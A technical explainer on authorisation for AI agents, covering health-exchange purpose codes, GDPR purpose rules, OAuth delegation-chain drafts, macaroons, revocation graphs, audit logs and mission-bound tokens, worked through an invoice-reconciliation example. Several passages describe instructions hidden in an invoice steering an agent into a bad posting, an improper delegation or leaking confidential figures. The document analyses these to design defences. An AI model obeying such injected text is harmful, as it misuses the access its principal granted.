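- Health Gorilla (2026) rejects the allegations and says it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of them. It asked the court to dismiss the case as a governance dispute that belonged in the networks' own contractual process, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*.
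- LlamaLab (2026), which retrieves records for patients and their legal teams, denies everything. It says that it belongs to neither exchange framework and has no connection to the other defendants.
- GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing and settled, as TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports. OCHIN (2026), one of the plaintiffs, refers to the outcome as a stipulated judgment, meaning one whose terms the parties agreed on.
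- SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, stood accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. It now says it doesn't know who took them, and Epic dropped its claims against it in June, as reported by Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*.

GuardDog's admission is the strongest evidence that at least some of the misuse happened. The allegations against Health Gorilla and LlamaLab were still unproven in June. If SelfRx is right, the exchange also had an identity problem, because the trail led to a company that can't say who was using its name.

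One allegation bears on the third check in *Hippocratic Databases*, the comparison with normal behaviour. The plaintiffs say that the defendants added clinically useless documents to the exchange to look as though they were treating patients. According to King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector*, a law firm's summary, the complaint also accuses them of manipulating metrics to resemble an ordinary provider. If so, the defendants knew what honest behaviour looked like and copied it. A detector of unusual queries would be less effective against someone who had studied it than against a careless thief.

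### What a self-declared purpose is good for

A requester who is willing to lie can send a false purpose code, and vetting only limits which organisations may send one. A stronger check would tie each request to evidence that the requester doesn't control. For Dana's cardiologist, that could be an appointment that Dana has confirmed, or an insurance claim that follows within a few weeks. Emergencies and unpaid care would need exceptions. A claim would arrive too late to stop the first false request, but checking for claims could stop later ones.

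The code is still useful after the request has been made. A company that sends T-TRTMNT has made a specific statement in a contractual setting, which an investigator can try to prove false. If the request had included only the names of an organisation and a patient, the company could later argue that it had never claimed to be treating anyone.

An agent could also state a false purpose by mistake. Agent A, for example, may label the bad $420 adjustment "Reconciliation". Vetting Dana's company wouldn't reveal the problem, but comparing the posting with the supplier's original freight bill might.

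### Purpose in European data protection law

The purpose rule in XACML enforces principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 1980. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes similar principles binding for personal data. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, an organisation that has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and which safeguards apply.

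Article 30 requires organisations to keep a written record of their processing, with a partial exemption for smaller ones. The record must include the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and the kinds of recipients. Regulators can ask to see it.

If some of Dana's suppliers are self-employed, their invoices contain personal data. Her company's Article 30 record might then have an entry reading "pay suppliers and reconcile their invoices". That entry covers the work of Agent A and of every clerk and program doing the same job. It doesn't have to name Agent A, and the ledger doesn't have to check it before accepting a posting. If Dana's successor moves Agent A to travel expenses, the company may already have an entry for those. The Article 30 record would then be in order even though nobody had updated the agent's own purpose.

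The record could still help with the lack of a shared vocabulary for purposes. A company that must maintain a list of purposes could number them and put the number in each agent's directory entry and tokens. Other companies wouldn't understand the numbers, but the company's own ledger could compare them. Dana would also have to choose an existing purpose or ask for a new one.

### TEFCA's answers to the five questions

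1. Which software is acting? TEFCA's directory identifies the organisation behind a connection. The purpose rules don't require a request to identify the program or agent that sent it.
2. For whom is it acting? For a principal such as the cardiologist's clinic. SelfRx's account suggests that the name on a request may not lead to whoever was really behind it.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? The code determines whether the record holder must reply about a given patient. By default, a required reply includes a standard set of data, however narrow the medical need.
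4. Through what chain did its authority come? Written agreements must connect each delegate back to the principal, which must also have authorised the delegate's queries.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? The code gives a broad reason for each request, on the requester's word. It doesn't link the request to a particular visit or show whether the treatment has ended.

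## Delegation chains carried inside tokens

On the health networks, written agreements connect a delegate to the clinic it works for. Agents can delegate to one another in seconds, so several recent proposals put the evidence of delegation in the token instead. OAuth's nested "act" field lists the agents, but it doesn't record the limits set at each step, and no agent signs it.

### A delegation token that Dana signs

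Much of the later work builds on *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which proposed using three tokens. The first is an ordinary ID token, issued by a sign-in service, that shows who Dana is. The second describes Agent A and can include its capabilities and known limitations. The third is new: a delegation token that Dana signs herself. It refers to the other two, for instance through a hash of each, and has an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it. A ledger that trusts the sign-in service can then verify that Dana authorized Agent A.

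In ordinary OAuth, the authorization server signs the token, so the ledger relies on the server's assurance that Dana approved the request. Dana's own signature would be stronger evidence, but few finance managers keep their own signing keys. Software would presumably hold her key and sign when she clicked, and the ledger would have to trust that software.

The delegation token can also carry a summary of the agent's goal. South and colleagues suggest that a service could use this summary to direct the agent to useful functions. They prefer structured rules about resources for deciding what the agent may do, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different settings. A language model could draft the rules from Dana's plain instructions, and she would review them before they took effect.

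### The "delegation_chain" claim

Dana's signature covers the step from a person to an agent. For the steps that follow, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token field called "delegation_chain". It is a June Internet-Draft by people at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, and it expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it.

The field holds an ordered array, with one record for each time an agent passes authority to another. The newest record comes first.

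| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Required | The agent passing on authority |
| delegatee_id | Required | The agent receiving it |
| delegation_timestamp | Required | The time of the delegation |
| scope | Optional | The scopes passed on |
| delegated_policy | Optional | More detailed limits that software can enforce |
| operation_summary | Optional | A description for human readers |
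| root_evidence_ref | Depends on the deployment | A reference to the person's original consent |
| delegator_signature | Recommended | The signature of the agent passing on authority |
| as_signature | Required | The authorization server's signature |

Suppose that Dana's grant to Agent A included "suppliers.read", and that the supplier-records company accepts tokens from her company's server. Agent B's token might then look like this, although the draft requires longer identifiers:

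```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "aud": "supplier-records",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-b" },
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "iat": 1791277800,
  "exp": 1791278400,
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "agent-a",
      "delegatee_id": "agent-b",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1791277800,
      "scope": "suppliers.read",
      "operation_summary": "Look up suppliers on Q3 invoices",
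      "root_evidence_ref": "consent-5521",
      "delegator_signature": "(signed by Agent A)",
      "as_signature": "(signed by the authorization server)"
    }
  ]
}
```

Dana appears only under "sub". Her approval gave Agent A a token with no chain, so the earliest record is the one from Agent A to Agent B. One passage in the draft also counts a record from the user to the first agent, but the worked examples don't include one. If Agent B passed the lookup on to another agent, the server would add a new record in front of this one. A resource server would then check that the agent delegating in the newer record had received authority in the older one.

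Both signatures cover the same fields. The server's signature stops agents from inventing or altering records, because they don't have the server's key. Because Agent A also signs, a compromised server could not fabricate a delegation from Agent A, and Agent A's operator could not plausibly deny a real one.

The draft recommends the agent's signature but doesn't require it, and the signature protects the scope only if the record includes the optional scope field. The draft defines a request parameter for the recipient's identifier but none for a signature or a summary, so it is unclear how Agent A would send either. A genuine signature doesn't show that the delegation was a good idea. If text hidden in an invoice leads Agent A to give access to a stranger's agent, Agent A will sign that delegation with the same key.

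Under Token Exchange, a resource server must ignore earlier actors when it decides on a request. Liu and colleagues instead want the server to check the status of every agent in the chain and reject the whole chain if any agent's identifier has been revoked. If an attacker took over Agent A and its identifier was revoked, the supplier-records company could then refuse Agent B.

Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so a chain of five steps, the recommended maximum, could take up 5 KB. Many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers. The server can instead store the chain and put a reference to it in the token.

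### Each step may only narrow

Every scope in the chain must be equal to or narrower than the one before it. The authorization server checks this before it issues a token, and the resource server checks it again. Agent A can therefore pass on "suppliers.read" without "adjustments.write". But the rule also means Dana had to include supplier records in the first grant, before anyone knew the reconciliation would need them.

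Detailed policies are harder to compare than scopes. Software may not be able to tell whether one policy in a general rule language is narrower than another, and a resource server may then rely on the authorization server's signature. Even the draft's example seems to break the narrowing rule. Agent A passes on a policy that allows the action "cart_op", and Agent B then passes on one that allows "inventory_check" for a single item. Read literally, the second policy isn't narrower, because the first would have refused an inventory check.

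A delegation may also pass to a company with its own authorization server, which must keep the chain in the tokens it issues. The draft gives two accounts of how the signatures are handled. In one, resource servers verify each record with the key of the server that originally signed it. In the other, the receiving server re-signs the older records. In that case, Agent A's optional signature would be the only evidence in those records that didn't depend on the second company.

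### Asking Dana again

The authorization server can require a person's approval before it adds a record:

1. Agent A asks the server for a token for Agent B.
2. The server replies that it needs Dana's approval and supplies a web address.
3. Agent A opens the address in Dana's browser. She sees which agent would get access, what it could do, the summary, and whether the delegation crosses to another organisation.
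4. Dana approves, and Agent A repeats its request.
5. The server confirms her approval, checks the scope and issues Agent B's token.

The server should request the user's approval when the recipient is new to the user, when the operation is risky, or when the delegation crosses to another organisation and no existing agreement covers it. Agent B is new to Dana, so its first lookup would normally need her approval.

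Dana may be asleep when that happens. She could give a standing authorization, such as "Agent A may delegate supplier lookups to any agent in this company", and the server could skip the approval. The work would continue overnight, but Dana would no longer see which agents got access.

### How near the chain comes to a purpose

The summary in Agent B's record describes the task in words an investigator can use. The investigator could use the consent reference to find the text Dana saw and the time she approved it. If her consent screen read "Allow Agent A to reconcile Q3 invoices", the investigator would also know the reason for the first grant.

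Neither field controls access, and many deployments may omit both. The draft's privacy advice is that a summary should contain only what an authorization decision needs, "not detailed descriptions of user intent or behavior". That is sensible when the token goes to another company, but it means the detailed reason has to be recorded elsewhere.

In the draft's longest example, a user agreed to let a shopping assistant manage a cart, and the assistant passed inventory operations to another agent. A note in the token records the difference between what the user approved and what the assistant delegated, and rates the expansion of meaning as "medium". A similar note could alert an auditor that Agent A had broadened Dana's instruction. But the note is optional, and the server in the example issued the token despite the expansion.

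The draft covers only linear chains, so it cannot show two agents delegating to the same helper. AAuth, a newer protocol for agents, has no chain claim by design.

### One way to name the actor

A delegation chain is less useful if each system names the agents differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for the "act" field across access tokens, transaction tokens and the grants that pass between companies. An agent that acts for someone must appear under "act", so systems don't have to infer it from "client_id". The "sub_profile" field gives the type of each party, so the ledger can distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary service.

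In McGuinness's example, Alice asks an agent to book a business trip. She remains the subject from her employer's systems to the booking company's internal systems. The actor changes from the agent to a booking tool when the tool takes over the request.

The profile would help Dana's finance department, where a dozen agents may share one client identifier. The ledger could control access by the pair of person and agent, for example by letting Agent A act for Dana but not for the trainee. Each company still has to decide which pairs to allow, and McGuinness leaves further details of a delegation to companion specifications. A token could combine this profile with "delegation_chain", whose newest recipient is already expected to match the agent under "act".

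In their April 2026 review, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. These two drafts address that gap, but neither is a standard yet.

### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

Under "delegation_chain", Agent A must contact the authorization server for each new delegation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can restrict and pass on without contacting anyone.

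The construction relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the supplier-records service has a secret key K and issues Agent A a macaroon. Agent A adds two restrictions before passing it to Agent B:

```
S0 = H(K,  "credential-77")                the service issues this
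S1 = H(S0, "operation = read")             Agent A adds a restriction
S2 = H(S1, "time < 17:00, 6 Oct 2026")     Agent A adds another
```

Each signature is the key for the next one. Agent A gives Agent B the identifier "credential-77", the text of both restrictions and S2, but not S0 or S1. When Agent B makes a request, the service uses the identifier to find K and computes S0, S1 and S2 in turn. It allows the request if its S2 matches Agent B's and the request satisfies both restrictions.

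If Agent B deletes the time limit, the token will be valid only with S1 as its final signature, which Agent B doesn't have and can't derive from S2. But the agent can use S2 as a key to add a third restriction, such as a limit to one supplier, and pass the result to another agent. Each holder can narrow the authority but not widen it.

A macaroon has two weaknesses as a record of delegation. Only the service that holds K can verify it, so Dana's auditor would need that service's help. The restrictions also don't identify who added them. A log could show that somebody had limited the credential to reading, but not that Agent A had done so.

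A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, which may be the most useful feature for keeping access tied to a task. Dana's company could run a service that confirms, for five minutes at a time, that the third-quarter reconciliation is still open. To add a restriction requiring this confirmation, Agent A would create a new key and encrypt it separately for the confirming service and the supplier-records service. The supplier-records service could then verify the confirmations even if the two services had no prior relationship. Once Dana closed the reconciliation, the confirmations would stop, and Agent B would lose access within five minutes.

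That does more to end access when the task ends than anything in "delegation_chain", although someone still has to mark the reconciliation as finished. Birgisson and colleagues also mention purpose among the things restrictions can limit. But a restriction reading "purpose = reconciliation" would be as weak as a self-declared purpose code if Agent B could supply the matching label itself.

### What agent proposals take from macaroons

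Several agent proposals keep the rule that holders can only narrow their authority. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects scopes based on the task's meaning and then uses macaroons to limit later delegation. Another proposal in their survey, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie authority to particular calls. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires each delegation step to reduce scope and to have the delegator's explicit authorization.

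The cryptography protects only the steps after the first grant. If a model misreads Dana's task and gives Agent A access to the payroll, every later step can validly narrow that access even though Agent A should never have had it.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings offline narrowing to OAuth and replaces the keyed hash with public-key signatures. The authorization server gives Agent A a token tied to Agent A's key. Agent A then signs a narrower token tied to Agent B's key. Agent B presents both tokens and proves that it holds its own key. Any resource server with the authorization server's public key can check the chain.

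Dana has to approve this kind of delegation in advance, including the maximum number of further steps. She doesn't have to approve Agent B individually, and the authorization server may never learn that Agent B exists. The token that Agent A signs is not allowed to contain the usual issuer and subject names, because a resource server couldn't verify them, so it identifies Agent B only by a key. An investigator would need a separate register to connect that key with Agent B, and the register could be long, since Li and colleagues recommend a new key for each token.

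The design also restricts what Agent A can add to Agent B's token. A purpose field is allowed only if a specification defines how it works in a delegation. Detailed limits need similar rules. Before Agent A could turn Dana's $500 limit into a $300 limit for another agent, someone would have to define how software checks that the second limit is within the first.

### When Agent A's authority ends

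Under "delegation_chain", if Dana withdraws Agent A's access, every token derived from her grant becomes invalid, including Agent B's. If Agent A withdraws only its delegation to Agent B, Agent B and any agents after it in the chain lose access, while Agent A keeps its own.

The supplier-records company still has to find out that Dana has withdrawn access. It can ask the authorization server about each token, subscribe to revocation notices, or rely on short token lifetimes of perhaps 5 to 15 minutes. Agent B's sample token runs from 09:10 to 09:20. If Dana withdrew access at 09:12 and the company relied on expiry alone, Agent B could keep reading supplier records for another eight minutes.

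Li and colleagues add the useful rule that a delegated token can't expire later than the token above it in the chain. But none of these mechanisms detects when a task is finished, so Agent A could keep delegating to Agent B after the reconciliation was done, until Agent A's own authority expired.

### Helpers with more than one delegator

Revocation becomes harder when agents share a helper. Suppose that Omar, who manages purchasing, has an Agent P that also delegates supplier lookups to Agent B. Agent B in turn uses Agent C, which belongs to another company, to translate addresses:

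```
Dana → Agent A ─┐
                ├→ Agent B → Agent C
Omar → Agent P ─┘
```

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws one delegation. Let G be the graph of delegations, e the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) the set of agents with at least one valid path from a trusted starting point. Then:

```
agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
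```

If Agent A withdraws its delegation, Agent B still has a path from Omar, so the set is empty. If Agent P had never delegated to Agent B, the set would contain both Agent B and Agent C.

Simpler methods get some of these cases wrong. Revoking Agent B and everything below it would interrupt Omar's work. If only Agent A had delegated to Agent B, a revocation confined to Dana's company would miss Agent C. When Dana's and Omar's agents withdraw their delegations together, software has to remove both delegations before it calculates who loses authority. If it calculates each withdrawal separately on the original graph, neither calculation finds an agent that loses authority, and Agent B keeps its access. In tests on random graphs, calculating separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases.

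The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the combinations, an agent had more than one delegator. The runs included 320 withdrawals where the agent still had another valid delegator. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while the method that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation removed that access every time. These results follow directly from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

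The researchers designed those workflows, so it is less clear how common shared helpers are. They also examined code from 28 outside LangGraph applications and found a shared node in 31 of 47 graphs. This suggests sharing is common, but the graphs show how control moves through a program, not who granted authority.

VERA treats any surviving path as sufficient, which would be wrong for a job that needed approval from both Dana and Omar. It also relies on other software to deliver revocation notices. If both delegations carry the same permission, Agent B could continue Dana's lookups on Omar's authority after Agent A had withdrawn. The supplier-records company could tell the two jobs apart only if each request identified its task.

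### Tracing a lookup back to Dana's instruction

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, approach the problem through logs. Their Internet-Draft from May proposes four types of record:

- Interaction records contain prompts, responses and approvals.
- Action records contain calls to tools and services.
- Delegation records show which agent passed what authority to another, and with what limits.
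- Authorization transition records show changes in permissions, such as a new approval or an expiry.

All the records for one piece of work share an identifier, and each can refer to the event that led to it. Dana's case might produce this trail:

```
int-001  Dana asks Agent A to reconcile the Q3 invoices
act-014  Agent A reads invoice INV-2231              parent: int-001
del-015  Agent A passes suppliers.read to Agent B    parent: act-014
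act-016  Agent B reads the supplier's record         parent: del-015
```

The sample delegation record in the draft has no purpose field. It needs a purpose field less than a token does, because an investigator can follow the references from Agent B's lookup to Dana's own words. The transition records would also supply much of the history that Janssen found missing from ordinary logs, since together they show what authority was in force at any moment.

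Each participant records its own part, and a service that is logically separate from the agent stores the records. The supplier-records company's entry could therefore reveal that Agent B's entry is false. A shared log can protect confidential prompts by storing only a hash of their text. Dana's company can also replace the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves its systems. The supplier-records company could quote that identifier in a complaint, but only Dana's company could trace it to her.

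Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, or a misaligned model. Text hidden in an invoice causes a related problem. The good and bad $420 adjustments would each have a valid chain and a trail leading through an invoice to Dana's instruction, so an investigator would still have to read the invoices to tell them apart.

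Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent and keeping delegation chains accountable as separate gaps. A system that addresses both, as the experimental SentinelAgent tries to, must check what a delegation means as well as its signatures.

### Delegation chains' answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? A "delegation_chain" record identifies both the agent that delegates and the agent that receives authority. Offline tokens may identify an agent only by its key.
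2. For whom is it acting? In the OAuth designs, "sub" can lead to Dana. A macaroon need not identify her.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? Each step can carry its own scope and detailed limits, and later steps may only narrow them.
4. Through what chain did its authority come? "delegation_chain" gives a signed path from Agent A to Agent B, with Dana as the subject. It doesn't cover agents with several delegators, which VERA does.
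5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? An optional summary and a reference to Dana's consent may supply the reason. Access ends with the task only if someone revokes it or a restriction requires fresh proof that the task is open.

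## Mission-Bound Authorization: an approved task stored beside the tokens

When a token carries a delegation chain, Dana's reason for starting the work appears only in an optional summary. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes storing the approved task as a record on the authorization server. Every token would refer to that record, called a mission, and the server would stop issuing tokens for a mission once it ended. The proposal is the first version of an Internet-Draft, dated 6 July 2026, and expires on 7 January 2027 unless McGuinness renews it.

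### Valid tokens for cancelled work

Suppose Dana decides on Wednesday that outside accountants will finish the reconciliation, and nobody stops Agent A. The agent keeps renewing its access with genuine tokens, and every request falls within the granted scopes. The ledger checks the access token and the authorization server checks the refresh token, but neither checks whether Dana still wants the work done. McGuinness describes this as a credential that stays secure while its work has "quietly become unauthorized". McGuinness's earlier series, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, addresses whether a delegated mission should still be running.

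OAuth servers already store several records that resemble an approved task. A consent record proves that Dana once approved something, but it doesn't govern what happens afterwards. A refresh token extends access without recording what the access is for. A Rich Authorization Requests entry can hold the $500 limit, but as *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* points out, it carries authority and not a task. A June draft on agent identity by Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors has a section on the agent's mission but, according to McGuinness, doesn't specify how to turn a mission into permissions.

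Many companies describe tasks in a ticketing system, but *The Mission Model*, one of McGuinness's articles, argues that putting a ticket number in the token isn't enough, because a ticket reference neither limits authority nor revokes it. That is true of an ordinary ticket. A company could program its authorization server to stop issuing tokens when a ticket closes, but it would then have built part of a mission itself.

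### From an instruction to a list of permissions

McGuinness's worked example involves the same job as Dana's. The agent's software first turns her instruction into a structured description called a Mission Intent. It sends the description directly to the authorization server instead of through Dana's browser, where someone could more easily tamper with it.

| Field | Status | Entry in the invoice example | Effect on access |
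|---|---|---|---|
| goal | Required | "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." | Helps the server choose permissions |
| resources | Required | The ledger's web address | Permissions can't extend beyond these |
| constraints | Optional | Only Q3 invoices; only entries under $500 | Help the server choose permissions |
| proposed_authority | Optional | None | Sets an upper limit on the permissions |
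| success_criteria | Optional | All invoices reconciled; every adjustment refers to an invoice | None |
| purpose | Optional | "urn:example:purpose:reconcile" | None |
| expires_at | Required | The end of 31 December 2026 | Stops new tokens after that time |
| controls | Optional | Multi-factor sign-in for the approval; at most 200 token issues | The server enforces both |

The server treats all of this as an untrusted proposal. It works out which permissions the task needs from the goal, the constraints and the company's own policy. In the example it arrives at two:

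| | Reading | Posting |
|---|---|---|
| Action | invoices.read | journal-entries.write |
| Limit | Invoices issued from 1 July to 30 September 2026 | 500.00 USD for each posting |
| Delegation | To other AI agents, at most two steps away | None |

These permissions follow the instruction closely but not perfectly. The goal was adjustments under $500, but the limit also allows one of exactly $500. If a supplier bills September freight on 3 October, Agent A can't read the invoice, because the date limit applies to the date of issue. The draft also sets no cap on the total of all postings, which McGuinness leaves to an experimental companion draft.

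Such limits do help with open-ended work. Nobody can list the necessary adjustments before Agent A has read the invoices, so McGuinness recommends conditions that apply to every record the agent might access, such as a period, a customer or a maximum amount.

Another company's server might derive different permissions from the same request. It might leave out posting, or also let Agent A read credit notes. McGuinness regards this as intended, because each company sets the policy for its own data and OAuth servers already differ in what they grant for the same scope. The draft standardises the format of the permissions, so a ledger can enforce them however the server derived them.

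How well that reply works depends on the server's method. The client can fill in "proposed_authority" with a list of exact permissions. The server may then narrow the list but not add to it, and the same request under the same version of the company's policy must always give the same result. A server that uses a language model to interpret the goal can't guarantee this. McGuinness allows such servers, but asks them to disclose that their results may vary and to save their inputs for review. Companies should probably use the list where they can, because if a model interprets the goal, Dana has to notice any misreading of "reconcile" on the approval screen.

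### Dana's approval and the two hashes

The approval screen has to show Dana the permissions themselves, with the goal and expiry date as context. Showing only "Reconcile Q3 invoices" would break the rules, because she couldn't tell if the server had turned that sentence into the wrong permissions. The screen must also keep the agent's wording visibly separate from the server's list, so that an agent can't write a goal that looks like an official permission.

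A manager may approve a mission on someone else's behalf, and the record then names both people. The record can list only one approver, so a company that requires two signatures for financial work must collect the second one elsewhere.

When Dana approves, the server creates the mission and computes two hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different one. In simplified form:

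```
intent_hash    = SHA-256("mission-intent", issuer, task description)
authority_hash = SHA-256("mission-authority-set", issuer, permissions)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The server puts the data into a fixed format before hashing it, because a stray space would change the hash. Including the issuer prevents anyone from passing off one server's approved task as another's. McGuinness uses two hashes because a token carries the permissions but not the task description, and an auditor may want to check the description alone.

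The hashes can reveal later changes to the record, but they can't prove that Dana understood the screen or that it showed her what the server recorded. "authority_hash" gives more protection against the company's own administrators than "intent_hash" does, because every token includes it and so copies leave the server. The basic token doesn't include "intent_hash". If an administrator rewrote the task and replaced its hash, an auditor would find a mismatch only with a copy of the original hash from somewhere else.

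Only the mission's state may change in the record after approval, and the company must keep the record for a declared period after the mission ends. An investigator could therefore still see that Dana approved the mission after her successor had taken over the agent. Microsoft's sponsor field would by then show the successor.

### Comparing a new token with the approved permissions

Agent A doesn't need all its permissions for every request, so the server can issue narrower tokens. It may put a permission X in a token only if X fits within some permission Y that Dana approved:

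```
X fits within Y  ⟺  X's resource is within Y's resource
                    and every action in X is within an action in Y
                    and X keeps every limit in Y, at least as strictly
```

For the invoice example, this gives:

| Permission in the new token | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read August invoices | Yes | August falls within the third quarter |
| Read invoices, with no dates | No | It drops a limit |
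| Post up to $300 | Yes | The limit is lower |
| Post up to €300 | No | The draft has no rule for converting currencies |
| Read supplier records | No | Dana approved only the ledger |

The "delegation_chain" draft made it hard to tell whether one detailed policy was narrower than another. McGuinness avoids most of this problem by defining a few common limits, each with its own comparison rule. They cover an amount, the earliest and latest dates of issue, the customer organisation that owns a record, and the internet domain of a recipient. Companies can add other limits but must write the comparison rules for them.

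A ledger that supports missions must refuse a request if it can't enforce every limit in the mission. An older ledger that reads only scopes would miss the $500 limit, so companies that rely on that limit must send postings through a server that enforces it. They should also configure the ledger to reject tokens that have no mission. Otherwise, Agent A could use an ordinary token that stays valid whatever happens to the mission.

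### What Agent B receives

Suppose Agent A asks Agent B to read some of the invoices in Dana's own ledger. Agent B's token might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "agent-a",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "iss": "company-authorization-server",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  },
  "aud": "company-ledger",
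  "iat": 1791277800,
  "exp": 1791278100,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "mission_resource_access",
      "actions": ["invoices.read"],
      "resource": "https://ledger.example",
      "delegation": {
        "allowed_delegates": [{ "sub_profile": "ai_agent" }],
        "max_depth": 2
      },
      "constraints": {
        "resource_issued_before": "2026-09-30T23:59:59Z",
        "resource_issued_after": "2026-07-01T00:00:00Z"
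      }
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of Agent B's key)" },
  "mission": {
    "id": "mission-5521",
    "issuer": "company-authorization-server",
    "authority_hash": "(hash of everything Dana approved)"
  }
}
```

The server removed the permission to post because Dana's approval didn't allow it to be delegated. The "cnf" field binds the token to Agent B's key.

"client_id" still identifies Agent A, the agent that Dana approved, while "act" identifies Agent B. A ledger that logged only the client identifier would attribute Agent B's requests to Agent A, so McGuinness requires ledgers that support missions to read "act" before they log or authorize the caller. The hash also covers the posting permission. The ledger can't recompute the hash from this token and would normally use it only as a reference for auditors.

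For Agent B to do its usual job of looking up suppliers at another company, Dana would have to approve supplier records as a second resource and allow delegation for it. A companion draft covers the step to the other company's authorization server. The reference to the mission crosses unchanged, but the list of actors doesn't, and the count of delegation steps restarts from zero. The supplier-records company could tell which mission the lookup belonged to, but the credential that crossed wouldn't show that Agent A had passed the work to Agent B.

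### When the mission ends

A mission in the basic draft can be active, revoked or expired. The server checks the mission's state each time it issues or renews a token for Agent A or Agent B, and refuses unless the mission is active. Dana or an administrator can revoke the mission by its identifier, without finding the tokens. If Dana had revoked it on Wednesday, Agent A's next renewal would have failed.

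Tokens that the server has already issued keep working until they expire, so Agent B could go on reading invoices for up to five minutes. McGuinness accepts this delay because it lets the ledger check a token without contacting the authorization server, and recommends short token lifetimes to limit it. A company that wants a faster cut-off can have the ledger check the mission's state on every request.

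A delay of a few minutes seems acceptable for reading invoices one at a time, but it would be too long for a bulk export as quick as the one in the Drift thefts. Neither method undoes a posting that Agent A has already made.

The limit of 200 token issues is a weaker safeguard. Used one after another, 200 five-minute tokens give about 16 hours and 40 minutes of access. An agent that needed one token a night would use fewer than 80 between mid-October and the end of December, so the limit wouldn't stop it.

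Finishing the task doesn't end the mission either. One success criterion in the example is that all the invoices have been reconciled, but the server may not use it to cut off access. If Agent A finishes on 20 October and nobody revokes the mission, the agent can still get new tokens until 31 December. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, a June 2026 article by McGuinness, describes a fuller version with seven states, including "completed", which the mission can reach when the agent reports that it has finished and the server confirms it. In the basic draft, "active" means only that nobody has revoked the mission and its end date hasn't passed.

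### A purpose field that may not affect access

The purpose in the example, "urn:example:purpose:reconcile", is a label for a kind of task. Each company or registry decides what its labels mean. McGuinness makes the field optional, reserves it for disclosure and audit, and says that nobody may use it to "derive, widen, or gate authority". The server therefore can't use the reconciliation purpose as a reason to grant or refuse a permission.

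McGuinness assumes in the draft that instructions hidden in an invoice may take control of Agent A. If a purpose could widen access, those instructions might lead the agent to claim one that allows more. Under the draft, only the permissions that Dana approved count, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the stated purpose.

The rule has other advantages that may have influenced the design. The client writes the label but has no reason to lie in it, because the label, unlike the treatment code on the health networks, grants no access. Dana can also judge the request from the list of permissions, without having to know what hidden effects "urn:example:purpose:reconcile" might have.

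The rule also prevents some useful checks, such as Byun and Li's comparison of a request's purpose with the uses a supplier has allowed. If a supplier ruled out credit checks, someone would have to turn that choice into permissions beforehand, for example by leaving bank details out of every credit-check mission.

A rule that let a purpose remove permissions but not add them would have kept most of the protection. A false purpose could then never give an agent more than Dana had approved, though the agent might choose the purpose that removed the fewest permissions. McGuinness's stricter rule is easier to follow, but under it a wrong label never causes a request to fail. If the software entered "reconcile" for every mission, the mistake might go unnoticed until an investigator relied on the label.

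People can still use the label, for example to search for active missions labelled "reconcile" once the books close and revoke any that nobody needs. The ledger can't log the purpose from the basic token, though, because the token's mission field holds only the identifier, the issuer and the hash.

The free-text goal has more influence than the purpose label because it is required and the server may use it to choose permissions before Dana approves them. An investigator would also learn more from it about why Agent A was working. But the agent's software writes the goal, possibly with a language model, so the investigator would be reading the software's version of what Dana asked for.

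### Whether an action serves the task

The mission wouldn't distinguish the good $420 adjustment from the bad one, because both fall within the limit. Even if somebody enforced the criterion that each adjustment must refer to an invoice, the bad one could pass, because its instruction came from an invoice.

The draft governs which tokens the server issues, which McGuinness calls "necessary but not sufficient" for controlling an agent. An agent under an attacker's control can still use everything the mission allows. If Dana had approved both reading confidential figures and writing documents, the agent could copy the figures into a document, because the permissions can't express a ban on combining the two.

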